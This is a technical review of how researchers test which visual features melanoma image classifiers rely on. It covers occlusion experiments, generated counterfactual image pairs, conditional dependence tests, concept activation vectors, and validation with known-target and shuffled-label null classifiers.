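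Most of these tests either add an artefact or leave it out, without varying its strength. Petrie, Larson and colleagues (2021) came closer to a prediction curve in *Quantifying acceptable artefact ranges for dermatologic classification algorithms*. They controlled each artefact, such as blur or a change of lighting, with a single variable and measured the accuracy of two networks over a range of values. A clinic can use an accuracy curve to decide how much blur to tolerate in its photographs, which it can't do with the curve for one lesion. However, the accuracy curve doesn't show individual flips if as many predictions become right as become wrong.

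### Covering the lesion

The most drastic edit hides the whole lesion. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, did this in three stages with 2,594 ISIC images. They blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible, then covered the outline with a black box, then enlarged any box smaller than 250 by 250 pixels to that size, about 70% of the picture. They trained and tested separate networks on each version.

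Bissoto, Valle and Avila repeated the experiment in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020) with the background erased as well. They replaced every pixel outside the lesion with that pixel's average over the training images, so that all pictures had the same background. The table shows the AUROC for both experiments.

| What the picture showed | Real background | Average background |
|---|---|---|
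| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Black lesion, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Black box over the lesion | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Black box over about 70% of the picture | 0.711 | 0.598 |

A network given images showing only a large black box and a strip of skin still scored 0.711, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Dermatologists had scored 0.67 in an earlier study, though on a different set of 100 images.

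These networks were trained on photographs with the lesion covered, so they could learn only from the rest of the picture. The experiment shows what information the rest of the picture contains, but a network trained on complete images may not use that information and may still rely on the lesion. A tester could instead cover the lesion only after training, but the training images would then have had no black boxes, so the box itself might affect the output.

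Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks*, dispute even the narrower conclusion. They point out that a box drawn around a lesion reveals its size, and that larger lesions are more often malignant. Without using a network, they ranked lesions by the share of the picture each lesion filled and got an AUROC of 0.72. The large boxes still gave 0.62, because lesions too big for the minimum box got bigger ones. In their view, the covered images don't prove that the ISIC data are biased.

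In the last row of the experiment with the average background, only the box differs between pictures, and the AUROC of 0.598 is close to the 0.62 that Bolelli and colleagues got from box size. So size and position seem to account for roughly half of the network's advantage over guessing, and the strip of real background for the rest. Size is a legitimate clue, as Bolelli and colleagues argue, but they are wrong to suggest that it could explain the whole result.

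Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge that the skin around a lesion can provide legitimate context for a diagnosis. To find out what the networks were using, they labelled seven artefacts by hand in every image, including hair, rulers, ink and bubbles in the contact gel. Each was only modestly correlated with the diagnosis. A network might combine several weak clues, but the researchers think the main clues are more likely to be differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. If so, a tester who adds visible objects one at a time will miss them.

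The 2019 study also tried the reverse, giving networks extra information that dermatologists use. Adding maps of five dermoscopic structures to the complete image didn't improve the results. Networks given only the maps did worse than those given only the skin around the lesion. The maps marked where a pigment network was, for instance, but not whether it was typical or atypical, so these results are only weak evidence that the structures don't matter.

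### Images generated to change the prediction

All of these tests start from a feature that somebody chose. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) instead fixed the outcome and searched for the change. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, they trained a network to change an image in whatever way moves the classifier's output, then asked dermatologists what had changed.

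They tested five classifiers: two smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection; two academic models, DeepDerm and ModelDerm; and SIIM-ISIC, a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. They used two generators for each classifier, one for dermoscopic images and one for ordinary clinical photographs.

The generator G receives an image x and a target c, which is one of ten ranges of the classifier's output, such as 0.1 to 0.2. Training minimizes a sum of three penalties:

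L = L_real + 3 · L_same + L_target

- L_real is high when a second network, the discriminator, can tell the generated image from a real photograph.
- L_target is high when the classifier's output for the generated image is far from the middle of the target range.
- L_same is high when the generator can't restore the original. If b is the range in which the classifier placed the original, L_same is the average of |x − G(x, b)| + |x − G(G(x, c), b)|, summed over the pixels.

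Suppose a classifier gives a mole a melanoma probability of 0.75 and the target range is 0.1 to 0.2. The generator might lighten the pigment until the output is about 0.15. It then receives the lightened image with a target range of 0.7 to 0.8 and has to reproduce the original mole, which it couldn't do if it had swapped the mole for a different one. The discriminator penalizes the faint pixel noise that is often enough to flip a prediction.

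In an earlier version of the technique, the discriminator compared each generated image with real images that had received the target prediction. This pushed the generator towards copying everything typical of those images, including features the classifier didn't use. DeGrave and colleagues removed this pressure by comparing generated images with real images of any kind.

The generator made two versions of each photograph, one intended to be classified as benign and the other as malignant. The researchers discarded pairs that did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold or that had visible flaws. Two dermatologists then separately reviewed the remaining pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which. They noted which image looked more like a melanoma and described every difference in their own words, so that a prepared list would not limit what they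 reported.

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most frequent difference for all five classifiers, on both kinds of image. The malignant version usually had the darker pigment, as a dermatologist would expect, except with ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it had never been trained on. The malignant version also tended to have more colours. On dermoscopic images, atypical pigment networks mattered for three of the classifiers, and a blue-white veil mattered most for SIIM-ISIC.

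The dermatologists also found differences outside the lesion that no ABCD edit would have tested. Smoother skin, without visible grooves, made Scanoma and ModelDerm more likely to predict malignant. On dermoscopic images, hair was usually associated with benign predictions, which fits the *LIMEcraft* example, where removing the hair made melanoma the most probable class. In clinical photographs, darker surrounding skin was associated with malignant predictions for every classifier. The pairs can't show whether the classifiers respond to skin tone or to dim lighting, but either could cause more false alarms for patients with dark skin.

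A pair of images shows that the whole set of changes moved the output, but not that each visible change contributed, because the generator may also have made changes too subtle for the dermatologists to notice. The researchers therefore tested one finding directly. The pairs had suggested that making an image pinker moved DeepDerm's output towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant. When the researchers used an ordinary program to shift the colour of 20,260 dermoscopic images, the outputs moved in the directions the pairs had suggested. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. The researchers couldn't check most of the other features this way, because no program could reliably add, for example, an atypical pigment network without changing anything else.

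The number of pairs in which a feature changed is a poor measure of how strongly the classifier responds to it. If a slight pink tint is enough to flip a prediction, the dermatologists may overlook the tint even though the classifier is extremely sensitive to it. Rare features also go unnoticed. DeGrave and colleagues give the example of coloured patches.

Agreement with dermatologists was a poor indicator of accuracy. Scanoma's output matched their judgments most closely on which image of a pair looked malignant, but other classifiers made more accurate predictions.

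Unlike a black-box test, this method requires the network's weights, because training the generator involves calculating how each pixel affects the classifier's output. The researchers extracted the weights from the apps' installation files and rebuilt the networks in their own software. The makers of several other classifiers refused to share their weights. A hospital that sees only output probabilities can't train such a generator, though it could test its product on image pairs made for another classifier.

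### Associations in unedited images

A tester can also leave the images alone and look for a statistical link between a feature and the output. To keep the diagnosis itself from creating such a link, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, compared lesions with the same diagnosis. If X is the feature, Y the true class and Ŷ the classifier's output, the question is whether

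X and Ŷ are dependent, given Y.

They used three tests and counted a feature as used if at least two of them found a link:

- Partial correlation subtracts the class average from each value and looks for a straight-line relationship in what remains. If melanomas average 0.80 in output and 1.7 in asymmetry, a melanoma with 0.90 and 2 counts as +0.10 and +0.3.
- The fast conditional independence test checks whether a decision tree, a model made of yes-or-no questions, can predict one of the two variables from the other.
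- The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion checks whether lesions that are similar in the feature also have similar outputs, which can reveal curved relationships.

The method needs only the classifier's outputs and measurements of the images, so it works on black-box classifiers. It also works for features that are hard to edit. For example, 20 of the 23 outputs tested were linked to the patient's age, and 4 to the patient's sex. All but one of the 23 were linked to coloured patches.

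The 23 outputs do not come from 23 independent classifiers. Nine come from melanoma networks of three types, and networks of the same type differ in how they combine the results for altered copies of an image. Six come from similar networks for seborrheic keratosis, and eight are the class outputs of one ensemble of five networks.

As a check, Reimers and colleagues tested four features that should hardly matter, such as which handwritten digit the lesion's outline most resembles. They found that the feature was used in 2 of 92 combinations of feature and output. None of the classifiers used the angle at which the lesion lay in the picture. This is compatible with the flips that Young and colleagues saw when they rotated images, because the classifiers that Reimers and colleagues tested combined results from many altered copies, which should reduce the effect of orientation. Reimers and colleagues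 also acknowledge that their method can't detect effects on individuals that leave the overall distribution unchanged, so it could miss opposite effects on different lesions that cancel out.

All nine melanoma outputs from the first group were linked to asymmetry and border. "Border" here means how circular the outline is. Because the result concerns shape, it is compatible with the weak and inconsistent boundary results of Stieler and colleagues, who changed only the sharpness of the edge.

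For dermoscopic structures, the Hilbert-Schmidt test found a link for 20 of the 23 outputs, but partial correlation found one for only 4. The researchers think this is because having many kinds of structure makes a lesion harder to classify but doesn't push it towards any particular class. On prediction curves, the same effect could appear as a fall for some lesions and a rise for others.

Even within a class, a link between a feature and the classifier's outputs doesn't prove that the classifier uses the feature. Suppose the only classes are melanoma and everything else. The second class includes nevi, which are common in young people, and keratoses, which are common in older people. If a network gave keratoses higher melanoma scores than nevi purely because of how they look, its outputs within that class would be linked to age. Testing within each specific diagnosis would rule out this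 explanation but not others, because features such as asymmetry and size are also correlated among melanomas. The formal argument assumes that the tested feature is independent of everything else in the image, and the researchers concede that clinical features are not.

### What the studies found about colour

Reimers and colleagues conclude that their classifiers do not use colour for melanoma. Most other studies found strong responses to it.

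| Study | What "colour" meant | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stieler and colleagues | one even tint, or added brown patches | edits to four lesions | output judged to change as predicted on all four |
| *LIMEcraft* | a new colour for the whole lesion | edit to one lesion | nevus became benign keratosis |
| DeGrave and colleagues | darkness, number of colours, pink tint | generated pairs, described by dermatologists | darkness most frequent for all five classifiers |
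| Reimers and colleagues | how many of six named colours occur | association within each class | link for 4 of 10 melanoma outputs |
| Bolelli and colleagues | hue and saturation | retraining on greyscale images | AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.956 |

Part of the conflict comes from how Reimers and colleagues summarize their results. Their table shows a link to colour for the ensemble's melanoma output and for all three outputs of one network type, DenseNet, so "not used extensively", their wording elsewhere in the paper, is a better description than "not used".

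The definitions of colour explain more. Reimers and colleagues counted a colour as present if a single pixel in the lesion had it, so one black hair could add black to the count and one reflection could add white. This makes the count a noisy measure of what a dermatologist sees, and noise weakens any measured link with the classifier's output. They suggest that networks may naturally favour shape over colour, but a noisy count could produce the same result. The count also ignores the lesion's darkness, which was the feature that changed most often in the generated pairs.

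A classifier can respond strongly to a colour edit even if its output is unrelated to the number of colours. For example, a classifier might use only darkness, giving benign lesions a melanoma probability of 0.3 if they are light and 0.7 if they are dark. If half of the two-coloured lesions and half of the four-coloured ones are dark, both groups average 0.5. The association test then shows no link, which is correct because the classifier doesn't use the number of colours. But evening out a dark lesion with a light tint lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.3, and the tester records a clear response to "colour". Rahman and colleagues saw something similar when a change in overall colour alone moved the outputs of their six classifiers.

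An association test can also link a classifier's outputs to a feature it does not use. If a classifier uses only asymmetry, its outputs may still be associated with the number of colours, because multicoloured lesions tend to be asymmetric. An edit that changed the colours and kept the asymmetry would not change the output. Association tests describe how outputs vary across real lesions, in which features occur together, whereas edits separate the features but produce images that are not real photographs.

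Training a network on greyscale images tests whether it can manage without colour. Bolelli and colleagues did this, and on images from the same collections their networks did nearly as well as networks trained on colour images. This doesn't show which features a network trained on colour images uses, since it may rely on colour when it is available. Greyscale images also keep most of the difference between a lesion's shades of brown.

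Results also differ between classifiers, so a result for one is a poor prediction for another. In the greyscale experiment, the AUROC on images from a hospital in Modena fell from 0.798 to 0.767 for one network type and from 0.787 to 0.686 for another. A pink tint shifted the outputs of DeepDerm and Scanoma in opposite directions. Reimers and colleagues trained three types of melanoma network on the same data, and only the DenseNets were linked to colour.

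To find out whether two methods really disagree, a tester has to run them on the same classifier with the same definition of colour. This is feasible for black-box classifiers because the association test and the colour edits need only outputs. If the number of colours is not associated with the output but an even tint changes the output, repeating the edit with the lesion's average colour as the tint would help to show whether the classifier was responding to darkness.

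## Checking the test on classifiers whose target is known

A perturbation test always produces curves, and someone who expects a melanoma classifier to use colour will find a rising colour curve convincing even if a side effect of the editing caused the rise. One way to check for such errors is to run the test on a known-target classifier, a network trained to detect one chosen feature. If the network has learned to detect blood vessels, adding vessels should change its output more than any other edit does. A null classifier, trained on shuffled diagnoses, shows how much response the test records when the training labels contain no information about melanoma.

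### Explanations that look right

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used shuffled labels to check heat maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the random labels, then made heat maps for new images, on which the networks could only guess. The guided backpropagation method still marked most of a handwritten digit as important. A simple edge-finding program that uses no network produces similar pictures. Viewers who see the digit neatly outlined cannot tell that the map does not explain the network's output.

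Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked explanations on networks that relied on a signal the researchers had planted in the training images. In one task, networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the planted signal was a hospital tag added to the images of children before puberty. To confirm that a network relied on the tag, the researchers used a simple perturbation test, adding the tag to other images and counting how often the prediction switched to the tagged class. Heat maps usually marked the tag, but they also tended to mark it for networks that ignored it. When the planted signal was a blurred background, none of the heat-map methods reliably revealed it.

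Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, applied the idea to drawings of skin lesions. A drawn lesion counted as a melanoma if it was asymmetrical, jagged, multicoloured or large, and surgical markings appeared more often beside melanomas. An earlier type of image generator produced realistic pictures but showed only one vague difference that changed the classifier's output. The researchers' own generator showed asymmetry, jagged borders, uneven colour and surgical markings as separate changes. A test can therefore produce realistic images and still miss some of what a classifier uses.

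The most thorough check so far is the November 2026 study by Rahman and colleagues, which used real dermoscopic images. They knew of no earlier study that tested explanations of dermatology classifiers on networks trained to detect clinical dermoscopic features.

### The generator and its colour fault

Rahman and colleagues' diffusion model has a control for each feature on the 7-point checklist, another scoring system for dermoscopy. The features are pigment network, blue-white veil, blood vessels, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures, which appear where part of a lesion has disappeared. The model's training images came from a 2020 ISIC collection that has no labels for these features, so they trained a network on Derm7pt, a smaller collection with expert labels, and used it to estimate them.

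They made a series of images by taking the seven control values estimated for a real lesion and moving one from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, while keeping the other six and the random starting noise fixed. For each control, they made 64 series from the values of benign lesions and 64 from those of melanomas. For some checks they added series based on two artificial profiles, one typical of benign lesions and one of melanomas, which gave four starting points in all. The effect of a control is the average change in a classifier's logit as that control moves from 0 to 1. Every image comes from the generator, so these series, unlike the 2021 edits, contain no original photograph.

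About four-fifths of the first images had average colours that are rare in real photographs. Everaert, Fitsios and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting the Signal-Leak Bias in Diffusion Models*, explain how such faults arise. During training, a program mixes each image x₀ with random noise ε, and the network learns to remove the noise. At the highest noise level the mixture is

x_T = √ᾱ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

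In most models ᾱ is small but not zero. In one widely used family, the noisiest mixture still contains about 7% of the original image. The noise hides this trace in any single pixel, but averaging over all the pixels of a 128 by 128 image makes the noise 128 times smaller, so the average colour is still detectable and the network learns to recover it. A new picture starts from pure noise, and the network treats the slight, accidental tint of that noise as the trace of a real image.

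In the melanoma generator, the average red, green and blue values of the starting noise explained 90% of the variation in the final colour. Rahman and colleagues fitted a linear formula to this relationship. They then chose a realistic target colour for each image, used the formula to calculate the noise averages that would produce it, and shifted the noise to match without changing its pattern. This brought the share of images with unusual colours below the 20% limit they had set beforehand. All images in a series share a target colour, but turning up pigmentation still changes their actual colour somewhat.

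### Measuring cross-talk

A second network, also trained on Derm7pt, measured all seven features in the generated images. Rahman and colleagues divided each change in a feature's reading by the standard deviation of that reading across 969 real images. Turning up pigmentation raised the streaks reading by 3.2 standard deviations and the veil reading by 7.2, more than twice as much as it raised the pigmentation reading. The control for regression structures raised the veil reading by 2.2, and the control for vessels lowered the pigment network reading by 1.1.

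The figure of 7.2 probably exaggerates the change a dermatologist would see. Veils are rare, so the reading probably varies little among real images, and a modest change can then equal several standard deviations.

Rahman and colleagues accepted a control if it raised its own feature's reading more than any of the other six controls did. The controls for pigment network, vessels, pigmentation and regression structures met this criterion at all four starting points. The pigmentation control also affects the veil, but it qualified because the criterion doesn't limit side effects. A classifier's response to that control therefore reflects everything the control changes, not only pigmentation.

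The readings are imperfect. On 200 images from another hospital, the second network detected veils, streaks and regression structures well, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.92. But it barely distinguished atypical pigment networks from typical ones (AUROC 0.58), which matters because only the atypical form is suspicious.

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) describes a way to limit cross-talk by confining generated changes to a small region. This works for a surgical marking beside the lesion, but less well for pigmentation and a veil, which can cover the same pixels.

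### A known-target classifier that had learned something else

Rahman and colleagues wrote the pass criterion into their code before running the first check. For each known-target classifier, the control for the target had to produce the largest positive and statistically significant effect at three or more of the four starting points. They trained one classifier to separate the quarter of images with the highest pigmentation estimates from the quarter with the lowest, and another to do the same for the veil. The pigmentation classifier passed at all four starting points but the veil classifier failed at all four, so the test was not valid under the rule they had set.

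The problem was largely with the veil classifier, which was a poor test of the method. Only 41 of the 33,126 images in the collection had a veil estimate of 0.5 or more, so nearly all of the roughly 1,130 training images in the "high veil" group had no clear veil. The two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil estimate, but by 1.22 in vessels and 1.12 in pigment network, and the classifier had probably learned these larger differences. Increasing vessels or pigmentation raised its logit by 4.9, compared with 1.2 for the veil. The veil control was also one of the three that had not met the criterion for controls.

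For the next set, the researchers paired each image that had a high estimate for the target feature with one that had a low estimate. The two images had the same diagnosis and were as similar as possible in the other six estimates. The paired groups differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the target and by at most 0.158 in any other feature. Rahman and colleagues used these pairs to train four networks for each of the four features whose controls had met the criterion. All 16 networks passed, with the target control raising the logit by 3.1 to 8.8.

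This result was partly circular, because the estimates used to match the pairs had also been used to train the generator. If the first network misclassified hair as vessels, for instance, the vessel control and the vessel classifiers could both reflect that error and still agree. Rahman and colleagues therefore matched new pairs using the second network's readings. They found 154 pairs for pigment network, 190 for vessels and 109 for pigmentation, and all 12 classifiers trained on these pairs passed. They found only 37 pairs for regression structures, fewer than the minimum of 50, so that feature remained untested.

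The 12 passes in the second check support the test for three features, rather than giving 12 independent confirmations, because the four classifiers for each feature were trained on the same pairs. The second check is also not fully independent of the first, because both labelling networks were trained on Derm7pt and may share its errors.

### Comparison with concept activation vectors

The researchers also tested a rival method on the matched classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which locate a feature inside a network, in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). The tester runs the network on images that show the feature and on random images, and records the values in one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of values. The vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points from "feature absent"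 towards "feature present".

The next step measures how the class logit h would change if the layer's values a moved slightly along that vector:

S = ∇h(a) · v

The final score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. If S is positive for 120 of 166 melanomas, the score is 0.72. Because any set of images produces some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with many random sets and discard features whose scores are not consistently different from 0.5. The method needs the network's internal values, so it can't be used on a black-box classifier.

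Rahman and colleagues' version of concept activation vectors identified the target of 11 of the 16 matched classifiers, compared with 16 for the counterfactual images. They blame part of the weak result on the last layers of the convolutional networks, where S is the same for every image and the score can only be 0 or 1. But 11 of the 12 convolutional networks passed and all four transformers failed, so the last layers can explain at most one of the five failures. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, suggest another cause, which is that the linear classifier can pick up signals unrelated to the feature if they help to separate the two sets of images, and the vector then points in the wrong direction. They propose a different way of calculating the vector, which Rahman and colleagues did not try.

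Concept activation vectors did pass on the faulty veil classifier. Their example images came from the same veil estimates as the classifier's labels, so both contained the same unintended differences in vessels and pigment network. A working method can therefore fail on a badly built known-target classifier, and another method can pass because it has the same flaw in its example images.

Matched pairs can also make a check too easy. Rahman and colleagues fitted a linear model relating each classifier's logits to the measured features of unedited images. The target had the largest weight for all 16 classifiers. But matching had removed most of the correlation between features in the training pairs, and such correlations are the main reason this kind of analysis goes wrong on ordinary melanoma classifiers.

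### Eighteen classifiers with nothing to find

The first check included a single null classifier, whose result looked excellent largely because its logits hardly varied. Their standard deviation on real images was 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. No control moved the null classifier's logit by more than 0.091, about 2% of the median largest effect on the melanoma classifiers, which was 3.99. After Rahman and colleagues divided each effect by the classifier's own standard deviation, the null classifier's largest response was 47% of the median for the melanoma classifiers.

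They then trained 17 more null classifiers, each with a different shuffle. The significance test flagged a positive response in 13% of the combinations of null classifier, control and starting point. Four of the 18 null classifiers would have passed as known-target classifiers for pigmentation, and one for pigment network.

One reason is that the significance test treats each series of images as an observation, so it measures whether this particular network responds consistently, which a network can do without having learned anything about melanoma. All of these networks started from weights trained on everyday photographs, so they already responded to colour and texture. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin et al., 2020) also shows that training on random labels aligns a network's weights with the main patterns in the images. Such networks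 later learn a new task faster than networks that start from scratch. Shuffling the labels removes the link to the diagnosis but leaves the network sensitive to images.

Rahman and colleagues therefore calculated a margin for each known-target classifier:

margin = (effect of the target control − largest effect of any other control) / standard deviation of the logits

A classifier with a target effect of 6, a next-largest effect of 2 and a standard deviation of 4 has a margin of (6 − 2)/4 = 1. For pigment network and vessels, all 16 known-target classifiers had larger margins than every null classifier, and for pigmentation 7 of 8 did. The four classifiers for regression structures had margins close to zero, from −0.06 to 0.04. They had passed the original rule only because it counted a lead of any size over the other controls.

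### What moved the melanoma classifiers

Increasing pigmentation raised the melanoma logit of all 15 classifiers trained on the 2020 ISIC images, by 3.12 on average. A rise of that size would increase a lesion's predicted melanoma probability from 0.10 to 0.72. The logit also rose in all six classifiers trained on HAM10000, by 4.01 on average.

The result is less striking when compared with the null classifiers. Pigmentation had an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations on the six ISIC melanoma classifiers in the main analysis and 0.23 on the null classifiers. But the 95th percentile for the null classifiers was 0.88, and one of the six melanoma classifiers did not exceed it. With 18 null classifiers, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 0.053, so even an effect larger than all 18 null effects would narrowly miss the usual 5% level.

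Cross-talk doesn't seem to explain the pigmentation result. In the 31 series where the pigmentation reading rose more than any other, the melanoma logit still rose by about 2 on average. DeGrave and colleagues, who used a different generator and dermatologists' descriptions, also found that classifiers respond to a lesion's pigmentation.

The finding on regression structures is much weaker. Turning up the control for these structures raised the melanoma logit by 2.17 in the six main ISIC classifiers but by only 0.53 in the six HAM10000 classifiers, and only one of the HAM10000 classifiers showed a clear rise. In unedited images, higher readings for regression structures went with lower melanoma logits in the ISIC classifiers after the linear model accounted for the other features. Rahman and colleagues could not explain this contradiction. Turning up the control for vessels lowered the HAM10000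 classifiers' logits by 1.08.

Networks of the same type, trained on the same images from different random starts, also varied in their pigmentation response, with a standard deviation of 0.73 logits. Someone who tests one network therefore learns little about how strongly another of the same type would respond.

All these results come from images of 128 by 128 pixels, in which fine structures may be hard to see. Networks supplied the feature labels, and no dermatologist checked whether the generated changes looked like the features they were meant to show. The classifiers also separated generated melanomas from generated benign lesions poorly, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.68. The researchers designed the matched pairs after the first check failed, and chose the margins and the analysis of cross-talk after seeing results. They fixed the later pass marks in code before each run but did not register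 them with anyone outside the team.

### Applying the check to boundary, colour, rotation and shift

No published study appears to have run the four edits of Stieler and colleagues (2021) on known-target or null classifiers. This check would take fewer resources than the diffusion study because the edits need no generator. To check the boundary edits, a tester could train a network to tell naturally sharp edges from naturally blurred ones, then apply the edits to its inputs. Sharpening the edge should raise the network's output for "sharp" and blurring should lower it, whereas the expected direction for melanoma is disputed.

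The tester needs a measure of edge sharpness that does not depend on how dark the lesion is. If brightness rises evenly from 60 in a dark lesion to 180 in the skin over 10 pixels, the steepness is 12 per pixel. For a paler lesion with a brightness of 120 and an equally wide edge, the steepness is only 6 per pixel, so a network trained on steepness would partly learn darkness. Dividing the total difference in brightness by the steepness gives the width of the edge, which is 10 pixels for both lesions.

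Each sharp-edged lesion then needs a partner with blurred edges, the same diagnosis and a similar size, outline, darkness and number of colours. The two photographs should also come from the same camera and be equally well focused, because poor focus blurs every edge. HAM10000 may not contain enough such pairs. *S-SYNTH* (Kim, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2024) describes software that simulates skin with adjustable features such as colour, hair and lesion shape. Simulated pairs could match exactly in everything but the target, although a network trained on them might respond differently to real photographs.

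Making the training pairs with the editing program would be a mistake, because a network could learn to detect the line that the program draws. It would then respond strongly to the boundary edit without having learned what a sharp edge looks like in skin.

Known-target classifiers for rotation and shift are easier to build, because exact pairs are available. For shift, a network can learn whether a lesion lies left or right of the centre from photographs and their mirror images. For rotation, another can learn whether an elongated lesion is upright or sideways from square images and their quarter turns. Random flips and rotations must be off during training because they would make the labels wrong. The rotation network's output should repeat every 180 degrees as the image turns. If it repeats every 90 degrees, the network is probably responding to the filled corners.

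The null classifiers should use the same training images and network types as the melanoma classifier, each with a different shuffle of the labels. All photographs of a lesion must still share one label after shuffling. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 null classifiers. The tester runs every classifier on the same edited images and divides each average change in logit by that classifier's standard deviation on unedited images. The hypothetical results below show the null classifier with the strongest scaled responses out of 19.

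| Classifier | Standard deviation | Boundary, logits | Boundary, scaled | Colour, logits | Colour, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge sharpness | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Null | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Melanoma | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The edge-sharpness classifier responds as it should. The melanoma classifier's boundary response is more than ten times the null classifier's in logits, but less than half the null classifier's after scaling, so it is not evidence that the network learned to use the boundary from training on melanoma. The melanoma classifier's colour response is four times the null classifier's.

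If the edge-sharpness classifier hardly responded to the boundary edit, a flat boundary curve for a melanoma classifier would not show that it ignores the boundary. If the edge-sharpness classifier responded more to the colour edit than to the boundary edit, the likely cause would be the tint, which stops abruptly at the lesion mask and can create an edge there. If both sharpening and blurring lowered its output, the editing program would probably be leaving traces that affect the output more than the change in sharpness does.

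Null classifiers are a poor standard for how much a melanoma classifier's output may change under rotation and shift. A good classifier's output should not depend on either, so it is not enough for it to change no more than a badly trained network's does. The tolerance should still come from repeated photographs of the same lesion.

A hospital can run this check even if its product is a black box, because it trains the known-target classifiers itself. It cannot retrain the product on shuffled labels. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, gives such retraining as an example of a check for heat maps. The hospital also cannot know which type of network the product uses, so it would have to try several types for its null classifiers.

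Known-target classifiers may also be easier to interpret than the classifiers they stand in for. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that, in language models with known planted behaviours, the success of interpretability methods depended strongly on how the models had been trained, and sometimes on the underlying model. A network trained on edge sharpness alone has one strong cue, whereas a melanoma classifier may give edge sharpness a small weight among many other features. Training a series of networks on data where sharpness predicts the label less and less well would show how weak a reliance the test can detect. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses a similar design, with X-ray classifiers trained under several levels of bias.
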